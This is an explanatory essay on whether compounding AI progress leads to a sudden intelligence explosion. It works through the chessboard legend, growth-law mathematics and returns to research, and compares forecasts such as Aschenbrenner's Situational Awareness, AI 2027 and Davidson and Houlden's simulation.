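# Whether compounding AI progress produces a sudden threshold of recursive self-improvement

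## The chessboard story and the idea of self-improving AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing some or all of the research that makes later AI systems better. AI companies already hand much of their programming to AI, and many people in the field expect the rest of the research to follow. Some of them expect AI to then jump suddenly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Others expect fast progress without a sudden jump, and still others expect modest gains. They disagree about what happens when improvements compound, with each gain raising the base for the next.

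People who expect a sudden threshold often cite an old story about grain on a chessboard. The story describes steady doubling, which is easy to confuse with recursive self-improvement.

### The legend and its second half

The inventor of chess shows the game to a ruler (an Indian king in older versions, an emperor of China in some modern ones), and the delighted ruler offers him any reward he likes. The inventor asks for a single grain for the first square of the board and twice as many for each square after that, so the second gets two grains and the third gets four. The ruler thinks this is a small request. The earliest known record of the story dates from 1256. In some versions the inventor becomes a high adviser, and in others the ruler has him killed.

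Square n holds 2^(n−1) grains, and the first n squares together hold 2^n − 1. The first half of the board therefore holds 2^32 − 1 = 4,294,967,295 grains, about 279 tonnes of wheat at 65 milligrams a grain, which a king could supply. The whole board holds 2^64 − 1 = 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains, or about 1.2 trillion tonnes, more than 1,400 times the world's current annual wheat harvest.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil applied the legend to computers. In *Turing's Prophecy*, the text of a June 1995 talk, Kurzweil (2001) pointed out that the first half of the board is fairly uneventful and that the emperor and the game's inventor get into trouble only on the second. He counted about 32 doublings of computer performance since the relay machines of the early 1940s and concluded that computing had just finished its first half of the board. Kurzweil (2000) gave the same count to a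 much larger readership in *The age of spiritual machines*.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two researchers at MIT, later asked the same question about business computing and got a different date. *Race Against The Machine* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2012) credits Kurzweil with the idea and takes its doublings from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Wladawsky-Berger (2011) quotes their calculation in full. They started in 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count information technology as a category of business investment, and allowed 18 months per doubling, so 32 doublings took 48 years and ended in 2006. They admitted that nobody could answer the question precisely and called this a reasonable estimate. As early products of the second half they named Google's self-driving car, machine translation and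 Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. McAfee's later slide talk *The Second Machine Age*, named after the pair's next book, shows the sum "1958 + 32 * 1.5 = 2006", and a review of the book by InfoQ reports the same year.

### Why the halfway line is not special

So computing entered the second half of the chessboard in 1995 or 2006, depending mostly on which year counts as square one. Other starting years are just as defensible. Kurzweil also held that the 18-month trend went back to the card machines of the 1890 US census, and 32 doublings from there end in 1938, before anyone had built an electronic computer. With the 1958 start and the 12-month doubling that Gordon Moore reported in 1965, the second half begins in 1990. With a 24-month doubling, it begins in 2022. Nothing in the behaviour of computers singles out any one of these years.

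The board itself has the same problem. Every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. The fifth holds 16, and the four before it hold 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. The same pattern holds at the middle of the board, where the 33rd square has 4,294,967,296 grains, one more than the entire first half. Someone who could see only the ratios between squares could not tell which part of the board they were looking at.

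A steady exponential looks sudden when it reaches a fixed external limit. Suppose the king's granary holds a million tonnes of wheat. He has handed over less than 1% of it after 37 squares, about 7% after 40 and 57% after 43, and the 44th square empties the granary. Its keeper would have good reason to call this a sudden catastrophe, although the rule has been the same since the first grain. A granary a thousand times larger would last only ten squares longer. The halfway line of the board would matter only if the granary held 279 tonnes, because the wheat would then run out there.

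With AI, the usual outside mark is human ability. Swords's essay *The second half of the chessboard*, from early 2026, is a typical recent use of the metaphor. It relies on measurements by METR, a research organisation that rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could handle tasks of a few seconds. By early 2026 the best systems could handle tasks of fifteen hours or more. The length had doubled about every seven months, and more recently closer to every four. Swords complains that company boards and ministers are still thinking about the first half of the board.

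By the essay's own numbers, though, AI was in the first half of the chessboard too. Going from three seconds to fifteen hours takes about 14 doublings, so if GPT-2 was on the first square, the systems of early 2026 were on the fifteenth. Fifteen hours matters because it is already longer than a working day of about eight hours, and a 40-hour working week is less than one and a half doublings away. Swords's practical warning therefore still holds. An employer who dismissed AI's progress from seconds to minutes may have little time before it goes from minutes to weeks. But the warning is about a mark that AI will soon pass, and it gives no reason to think that the doublings themselves will speed up.

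It also matters what is doubling. A January 2018 blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) noted that computing power had grown roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, which is about 33 doublings, just past the middle of the board. The post called this growth a big deal but said it had not changed the nature of human existence, because people don't want computing for its own sake and have to find ways to turn it into things they do want, such as health. The claim about human existence may seem less convincing in 2026, but the distinction still holds. We can conclude little about how much one quantity has changed from the number of times something it depends on has doubled.

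### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's term

In the chessboard story, the inventor's bargain fixes the growth rate in advance, and the grain on one square does nothing to produce the grain on the next. Self-improving AI would help produce its own improvements, and its rate of improvement would rise as it became more capable.

The idea of a critical point in such a process is older than the field of AI safety. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on a critical size above which machines that build machines can become "explosive". But the argument usually cited comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing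 machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. The premises imply a series of machines, each better than its maker, but not how large each step is or how long it takes. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, the second scores 110, and each later gain is half the previous one: 115, 117.5, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, forever, but none reaches 120. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the objection in economic terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or if something other than intelligence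 limits the process.

The CITP post used chess programs as an example. Their playing strength on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while the computers and algorithms behind them improved exponentially. If machine design works like that, intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly, and there would be no explosion. The example is weaker than it looks because a gain of 100 Elo points always multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. The post claimed only that machine design might resemble chess and that this possibility casts doubt on Good's certainty, which seems right.

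In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the premise that Good had left out, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) quotes it as the "proportionality thesis" in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection of definitions since 1965. If this is true, the steps no longer shrink in proportion, which rules out the series that stalls below 120. Whether anything like it is true of AI research is an empirical question.

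Good did not use the term "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues consider its origin unclear, but credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising it and plausibly with coining it. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) uses the variant "recursive self-enhancement". It lists this, along with extra hardware and the speed of transistors relative to neurons, among the reasons why AI might pass the human level by a wide margin and "very quickly by the standards of human timescales".

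Yudkowsky thought that recursion set AI apart from all earlier progress. Discoveries have made people better at discovering things, but the human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI that rewrites its own code changes the system that makes the discoveries. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky concluded that when a process that is good at developing other processes works on itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM" (a runaway rise). He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

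That prediction concerns a closed loop, but at AI companies people are still part of the loop. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in judging which goals to pursue. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. According to Cunningham, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the piece, has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, in which the AI companies' own productivity speeds up and the speed-up compounds. The broad meaning, AI doing part or all of the research, covers both versions and leaves open whether progress accelerates, which is the point in dispute.

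### What AI research consists of

These systems are models, which are very large mathematical functions that developers fit to data in a process called training. A model's capability depends mainly on training compute and the quality of the algorithms. Training compute is the amount of calculation in the final training run, which developers can increase with more chips, better chips or a longer run. The algorithms are the design of the model and the methods for training it.

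Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a better algorithm reaches that level with half the computing. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did by a factor of 700. That is about nine and a half doublings, or one every nine months. The researchers caution that a fuller account would also cover what models can do beyond predicting text, and would account for some improvements paying off more at large scale than at small.

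Finding better algorithms takes people and computing power. Researchers must test their ideas, usually in many smaller training runs, and the computing power they use for this is called experimental compute. Anthropic divides the human work into engineering (writing code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research in the narrower sense (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Research automation means AI taking over these tasks. Automation is full when AI can do every task of human AI researchers at least as well and as cheaply, even if the researchers keep their jobs.

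These parts form a loop. With a given amount of training compute, better algorithms produce a more capable model, which does more of the research that produces better algorithms. The generation time is how long one trip around the loop takes, from a system to the improved successor it helps build. Good's machine enters the loop already far better than every human at everything. Present-day versions of the argument start lower, with AI that can do the job of an AI researcher.

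### Three senses of "threshold"

Claims that AI is approaching a threshold can mean three different things. The table gives an invented example of each, using doubling times because they show the differences most easily. In all three examples, capability at first takes a year to double.

| Sense | Months taken by successive doublings | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A level is crossed | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Capability passes some fixed mark; growth need not change at all |
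| The growth rate starts to rise by itself | 12, 6, 4, 3 … | Each doubling comes sooner than the last, but capability is finite at every date |
| Growth heads for infinity at a finite date | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | Infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months |

In both of the last two rows, the first doubling takes 12 months and the second takes 6, but the later doublings differ. In the second row, the nth doubling takes 12/n months, and the total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which all the doublings are complete. In the third row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within 24 months.

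The emptying of the king's granary is a threshold only in the sense that a quantity crosses a level. Some economists have proposed similar thresholds for growth itself. In Cunningham's collection, William Nordhaus puts the "Singularity" at the point when economic growth passes 20% a year, and Tom Davidson calls growth "explosive" above 30%. These thresholds apply to a rate instead of a quantity, but they are still levels that somebody has to choose.

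Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for a growth rate that rises as technology improves, while people, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. AI progress could also speed up because companies hire more researchers and buy more chips, but that would not count. The acceleration does not have to last, since a bottleneck that did not matter at first may matter later.

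The same economists use "intelligence explosion" to mean growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Many other writers use the phrase more loosely, for any period in which AI improves itself at a sharply rising rate. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a threshold of the first kind exists only in an equation, which must stop describing the world before that date. David Roodman, whose model of economic history sends world output to infinity in this way, expected that a real explosion "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big", as quoted by Cunningham.

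A forecast can combine two of these senses. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose work is also in Cunningham's collection, describe AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company as a "critical threshold". This threshold is a level to be crossed, and they hypothesize that crossing it would set off a runaway feedback loop that makes the growth rate rise by itself.

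## When compounding growth accelerates and when it does not

Feedback from AI into AI research makes progress accelerate only if it outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Most models of this balance use the same short equation, and steady doubling, as on the chessboard, is a special case of it.

### The growth law

Let A stand for the thing that grows, such as algorithmic efficiency. The law is

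dA/dt = kA^p

The left-hand side is the speed of growth, meaning how much A gains per unit of time. The constant k sets the general pace. The growth exponent p determines how the speed depends on the size of A, so doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p.

We can work out from this how the time for each doubling compares with the time for the one before. Suppose A has just gone from 1 to 2. To double again, it must gain 2 instead of 1, but it now grows 2^p times as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 2/2^p = 2^(1−p) times as long as the first, and the same ratio holds between any doubling and the next.

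At p = 1 the ratio is 1, so every doubling takes the same time, as on the chessboard, and growth is exponential. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 0, for example, A gains a fixed amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. At p = 1/2, A grows roughly with the square of time. In both cases A eventually passes every finite level, but it falls increasingly far behind an exponential.

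When p is greater than 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction q < 1 of the time the previous one took. If the first takes time T, infinitely many doublings take a total of T/(1 − q). This total is finite, so the curve rises towards a vertical asymptote at a particular date.

With a constant p, any growth rate that rises by itself also leads to infinite growth in a finite time. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Growth can accelerate forever without an asymptote if the growth rate rises slowly enough, such as in proportion to log A (dA/dt = kA log A). Later doubling times then shorten much like the earlier series of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. Ord suggests that AI research might behave this way if each AI researcher benefited only weakly from the others. Only a narrow range of formulas behaves this way if improvement is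 continuous, but the range is much wider if improvement comes in discrete steps that each take some minimum time.

### Solomonoff's example on the chessboard

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, worked out a case with an asymptote in 1985, which Ord retells in round numbers. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI does all the research needed to keep it doubling. The AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so after the first doubling they work twice as fast and finish the second in one year. The third takes six months. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so p = 2.

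Getting from the first square of the chessboard to the last takes 63 doublings. If each doubling takes two years, the whole board takes 126 years. On Solomonoff's schedule, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years), so all 63 finish within four years. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half. The last 31, which run from the start of the second half of the board to the final square, together take about three hundredths of a second.

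The second half of this board happens suddenly because each square takes less time than the one before, but the halfway line is still not special. All the squares after the 11th fall within the last day and a half.

The original calculation, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is more cautious. It assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, and that this time falls to two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. A fixed yearly budget then buys more machines, which make the next machines cheaper. In his equations, the size of the research community reaches infinity in anywhere from under five to over 21 years, depending on the budget. With $10 million a year, this takes about 11 years if machines equal to the whole human community initially cost $100 million. Once the artificial community is large,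 it grows at a rate nearly proportional to the square of its size, so the exponent p is again close to 2.

In both versions, a research community of a given size and speed keeps doubling computing power at the same rate forever. In practice, Ord notes, Moore's law has needed more and more labour, as well as more capital, to keep going. A model of AI research has to allow for this growing need.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

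The usual starting point is the work of the economist Charles Jones. Earlier models of economic growth implied that more research would make growth faster, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. His equation for new technology is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The two exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

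The first, λ, accounts for duplicated effort. People who work at the same time get in each other's way or make the same discovery twice. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5 if λ = 0.6.

The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

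With a fixed number of human researchers, the Jones equation is the growth law with p = 1 − β, which is below 1 for any positive β, so the growth rate falls. It stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing, which is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth. Steady doubling in the past is therefore compatible with severe diminishing returns, if companies kept hiring researchers.

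AI changes the equation because software can supply the labour. Suppose AI has fully automated AI research and the stock of chips, C, stays fixed. If a better algorithm halves the computing needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Labour is then computing power times efficiency, L = C × A, and putting this into the Jones equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

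This is the growth law again, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The extra λ is the feedback from AI labour. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that the gain from additional AI researchers outweighs the rising difficulty of ideas.

The step L = C × A fits some efficiency gains better than others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes efficiency in running AI systems from efficiency in training them. More efficient running produces proportionally more copies. More efficient training instead produces a more capable system, so the formula must assume that the effective number of researchers rises in the same proportion, which the paper calls potentially questionable. Ord adds that such a model describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence, because an asymptote in A would mean unlimited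 numbers of AI researchers who need not be any cleverer than the first. He treats the model as a lower bound of sorts, since the AI researchers could also spend their time making themselves more intelligent.

### How p relates to the returns to research

Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration in terms of r = λ/β, the returns to research. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, which invites confusion.) Since r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, it crosses 1 at the same point as p:

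p − 1 = λ − β = β(r − 1)

The ratio r = λ/β is also the number of times A doubles when the total research ever done doubles, if research input has been growing at a steady rate for long enough. Tadepalli sums the Jones equation over time and finds that A^β grows with the running total of L^λ. Under steady growth, doubling all the research ever done goes with a rise in that running total by a factor of 2^λ. A^β then rises by the same factor, so A rises by a factor of 2^(λ/β).

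The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. At r = 1.2, doubling cumulative research produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency and, on fixed chips, 1.2 doublings of the AI workforce. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but the workforce has more than doubled, so it takes less time. At r = 0.8, the workforce less than doubles, so the next doubling takes longer and progress slows.

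The ratio r does not determine how fast growth accelerates. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2 and p = 1.1, and with a first doubling of one year, the asymptote is about 15 years away. If λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, r is still 1.2 but p is only 1.02, and with the same first doubling, the asymptote is about 73 years away. A forecast therefore requires p and the current growth rate as well as r.

Steady exponential growth requires λ and β to be exactly equal, a condition economists call a knife-edge. There is no obvious reason why two such different quantities should match, but a small mismatch can take a very long time to matter. If p = 1.01 and the first doubling takes one year, the asymptote is about 145 years away, and the first few doublings shorten too little for anyone to notice.

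### Two cases, one on each side of the line

With λ = 0.6, as in the first pair of values above, each doubling of the AI workforce raises the growth rate by 52%. With β = 0.5, the increased difficulty of ideas then lowers that higher rate by 29%, leaving a net gain of about 7%. Each doubling therefore takes about 7% less time than the last.

The second case keeps λ at 0.6 and raises β to 0.75, so that r = 0.8 and p = 0.85. With each doubling, the larger workforce still raises the growth rate by 52%, but the difficulty of ideas now cuts the result by 41%, for a net fall of about 10%. The tenth doubling takes about two and a half years.

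The table gives the number of doublings each case completes if the first takes one year, with the chessboard for comparison.

| Years since the start | r = 0.8, p = 0.85 | Chessboard, p = 1 | r = 1.2, p = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 10 | 16 |
| 14 | 8.9 | 14 | 40 |

After three years, the slowing and accelerating cases differ by only half a doubling. By year 14, the slowing case has had fewer than nine doublings and the accelerating case has had 40, with infinitely many more due in the following 11 months. Published estimates of r for AI research are uncertain enough to include both cases.

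The slower case is still fast by ordinary standards. A company that achieved nine doublings of efficiency in about 14 years on the same chips would be 512 times as efficient and have a very different product. The usual phrase for growth with p below 1, "fizzling out", describes the growth rate and can mislead readers about the total gain.

Extra chips change the pace in both cases but not the pattern. Doubling computing power multiplies k by 1.5, which brings the asymptote in the first case forward from about 15 years to about 10. In the second case every doubling gets shorter, but the tenth still takes two and a half times as long as the first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using a different model with delayed feedback. More money or more researchers can produce rapid progress without self-amplification, and a self-amplifying loop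 can at first be too slow to distinguish from ordinary acceleration.

### Why the models fail before infinity

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The equation, given in Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, is the growth law with p close to 2. It predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) explains that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way.

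The equation did well for a surprisingly long time. Willms found that population was ahead of the equation's forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Population then fell behind because people chose to have fewer children. The equation gives about 18 billion people ten years before the predicted date, but there were only a little over 8 billion when that date arrived.

Von Foerster's equation fitted nearly two thousand years of population data and then predicted growth well for three decades, but the extrapolation failed when the behaviour behind it changed. This would probably not have surprised von Foerster, who expected social, biological or ecological limits to bring population under control before the predicted doomsday, according to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026).

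The people who build such models of AI take a similar view. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, but he thinks such a model can still accurately describe much of the rise.

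Several things could slow the rise before the asymptote. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, no matter how many people work on them, and that hardware can run only so fast. Each trip around the loop also takes some time. They expect r to drop below 1 eventually because computation has physical limits, but are uncertain how much progress is possible before then. They also warn that economists have checked these models only against growth of a few percent a year, and that an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

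### S-curves

A growth process with a ceiling usually follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The standard equation adds one factor to exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling on A. When A is 1% of K, the factor in brackets is 0.99 and growth is almost exactly exponential. When A reaches half of K, the proportional growth rate has fallen by half, and it approaches zero as A approaches K.

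Suppose A starts at 1, initially doubles every year, and has a ceiling of a million. After 10 years, a pure exponential reaches 1,024 and the S-curve 1,023. After 15 years, they reach 32,768 and about 31,700, a 3% gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. After 20 years, the exponential has passed a million, while the S-curve is at about 512,000, less than one doubling from the ceiling. By year 25, the S-curve has reached 971,000 and almost stopped growing.

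A ceiling limits faster-than-exponential growth in the same way. If the growth law with p = 1.1 includes the same extra factor, the growth rate rises only until A reaches one eleventh of the ceiling, then falls. A more distant ceiling allows more acceleration. With room for a thousandfold improvement, the growth rate peaks at about 43% above its starting value. With room for a trillionfold improvement, it peaks at about 11 times its starting value. A dramatic explosion therefore needs a great deal of room for improvement as well as an r above 1.

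Burtsev's model behaves similarly. As research approaches the limit of what a given approach to AI can deliver, progress becomes so difficult that the feedback no longer amplifies itself. A new architecture or a scientific advance may move that limit, and self-amplifying growth could then restart.

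## The case that automated AI research sets off an explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI research meets both conditions in the growth equations: r is above 1, and the ceiling is far away. They also expect a jump that the equations don't include. Once AI can do a researcher's job, a company could go from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions without any new chips. Research would speed up at once, and the feedback would then build on that higher speed. Only the feedback, not the jump, can make the growth rate keep rising.

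### From thousands of researchers to millions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. The argument begins with AI that can do everything human AI researchers do. Aschenbrenner thinks this is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the whole job takes place on a computer and needs no robots or wet laboratory. Some of the field's biggest advances were also very simple, such as adding the input of a step in the model to that step's output.

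The chips to run these AI researchers largely exist already, because AI companies need them to serve customers. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). They count 500,000 tokens as a day's work, because models produced about that many in runs of up to eight hours on one set of AI research tasks. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to research, including the part that now serves customers.

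Automated researchers would have other advantages over new human hires. A company would need to train only one and could then copy it. Each copy could know the entire research literature and learn from what the others find. The company could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. In Aschenbrenner's example, cutting the workforce to a million copies lets each work at about 100 times human speed, up from about 5 times.

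This workforce then looks for better algorithms, which make it larger or more capable. A company can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that older technologies also have feedback, since better chips power better tools for designing chips. They think AI may differ in how much of the work it does. At full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

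They also suggest imagining an AI company with a tenth of its researchers, or with researchers who all work at a tenth of their speed. Its progress would probably slow dramatically, so a larger and faster staff should speed it up. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that lost most of its researchers would have idle chips, while millions of new researchers would have to wait for chips.

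### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner projected that AI companies would own tens of millions of AI chips by 2027. Assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, he calculated that the chips could run the equivalent of about 100 million people, soon at ten or more times human speed. A leading AI company had a few hundred researchers when he was writing, so he estimated that research effort would increase about a million-fold.

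Algorithmic efficiency was then improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Aschenbrenner argued that automated AI researchers could fit ten years of this progress into one, an improvement of five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. He compared this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. The new step would start from AI that was already as good as an expert.

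The prediction is more modest than the figure of 100 million researchers suggests, because it assumes that a million times the effort makes progress only ten times faster. In the Jones equation, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.17. With the λ of 0.6 used in the earlier examples, the same increase in effort would make progress about 4,000 times faster. Aschenbrenner assumed such a small speedup mainly because the AI researchers would have to share limited experimental compute.

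One of his two answers to the objection that ideas get harder to find was a rough calculation. Four years of progress at the usual rate multiplied efficiency by 100, while a leading company's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. An automated staff on the same chips would grow 100-fold along with efficiency, far more than the next 100-fold gain should need. But computing power also grew over those four years, and the calculation leaves out whatever that growth contributed to the efficiency gain.

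His other answer works even if r is below 1, because the jump alone could produce a lot of progress before it faded. In the earlier case with r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. If automation first makes progress ten times as fast, five orders of magnitude take about two and a half years instead of ten. The growth rate falls the whole time, so there is no self-sustaining acceleration, but people outside the company would have trouble telling the difference.

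*Situational Awareness* also contains a slower schedule, in case the last parts of AI research prove hard to automate. In that schedule, AI speeds up the research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27. It does more than 90% of the research in 2027–28 and at least triples the pace, and the tenfold speed-up arrives in 2028–29.

### The milestones of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a different method in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and forecast even faster progress. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* divides the path to superintelligence into milestones. For each milestone, it estimates how long human researchers without help from AI would take to reach the next one through better software alone, and how much AI at that level would speed up the work.

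| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed-up of AI research | Human-only years to the next milestone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define three levels of AI capability. AI reaches the first, the superhuman AI researcher, roughly when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human at AI research, and artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

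Over the 19 years' worth of work, the research speed rises from 25 to 250 times human speed. If it rises by the same percentage with each year's worth of work, the 19 years take less than four months, close to the scenario's three. At a constant 25 times human speed, they would take about nine months.

This method doesn't use r, but it needs numbers that nobody has measured. The forecasters' 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate, and from 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year estimate. For the date of superintelligence, it runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The scenario's exact months therefore illustrate the idea but are not reliable predictions.

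The group has changed its dates twice. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In November 2026, the group again named 2027 as the likely year for a superhuman AI researcher. METR had reported faster progress at Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already making progress there 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

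That also falls within the first stage of Aschenbrenner's slower schedule. But less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up was less than 4% under the group's most aggressive model. A model that can be this far off is poor evidence for any particular year, although the latest error counts in favour of the group's original view.

Even people who find this story plausible do not expect it to start at a single moment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, still finds it useful to speak of a point at which recursive self-improvement has clearly begun in earnest. By then people are less and less involved, progress is accelerating, and there is reason to expect the acceleration to continue through progress that would once have taken many years. This threshold is in the growth rate, and people might recognise it only after passing it.

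### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, assigns separate numbers to the jump, the feedback and the ceiling. The simulation begins when AI has fully automated AI research, which they define as being able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. They stipulated both figures of 30, since full automation could also mean one slightly better AI per researcher or a million much better ones. In the simulation, the stock of chips then stays fixed, and nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

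Software progress in the model depends equally on research labour and experimental compute. At the middle parameter values, doubling the AI workforce therefore makes progress only 23% faster. The rate at which ideas get harder to find, β, is 0.25, which gives r = 1.2 and a growth exponent p of 1.05. As software approaches its limits, r falls steadily to zero.

Three inputs drive the results:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
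| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden relied partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Asked for a single figure, they expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Since the model attributes half of past progress to software and half to extra computing, that mean implies a tenfold speed-up for software. When the researchers estimated the sources of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs and more small experiments, the figure came to 28. A simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden settled on 8 because weaker AI would probably have found many easy improvements before full automation.

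The estimate of r starts from data on computer vision, where the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, according to the research group Epoch AI. Davidson and Houlden doubled this figure because better training also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 1.7 because the stock of chips would no longer grow, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen by 2030. The result depends on the first adjustment, because without it the same sequence ends at about 0.6 and progress slows from the start. Forethought's separate check, which counts only gains in the efficiency of running AI, gives 1 to 2 but omits the later cuts.

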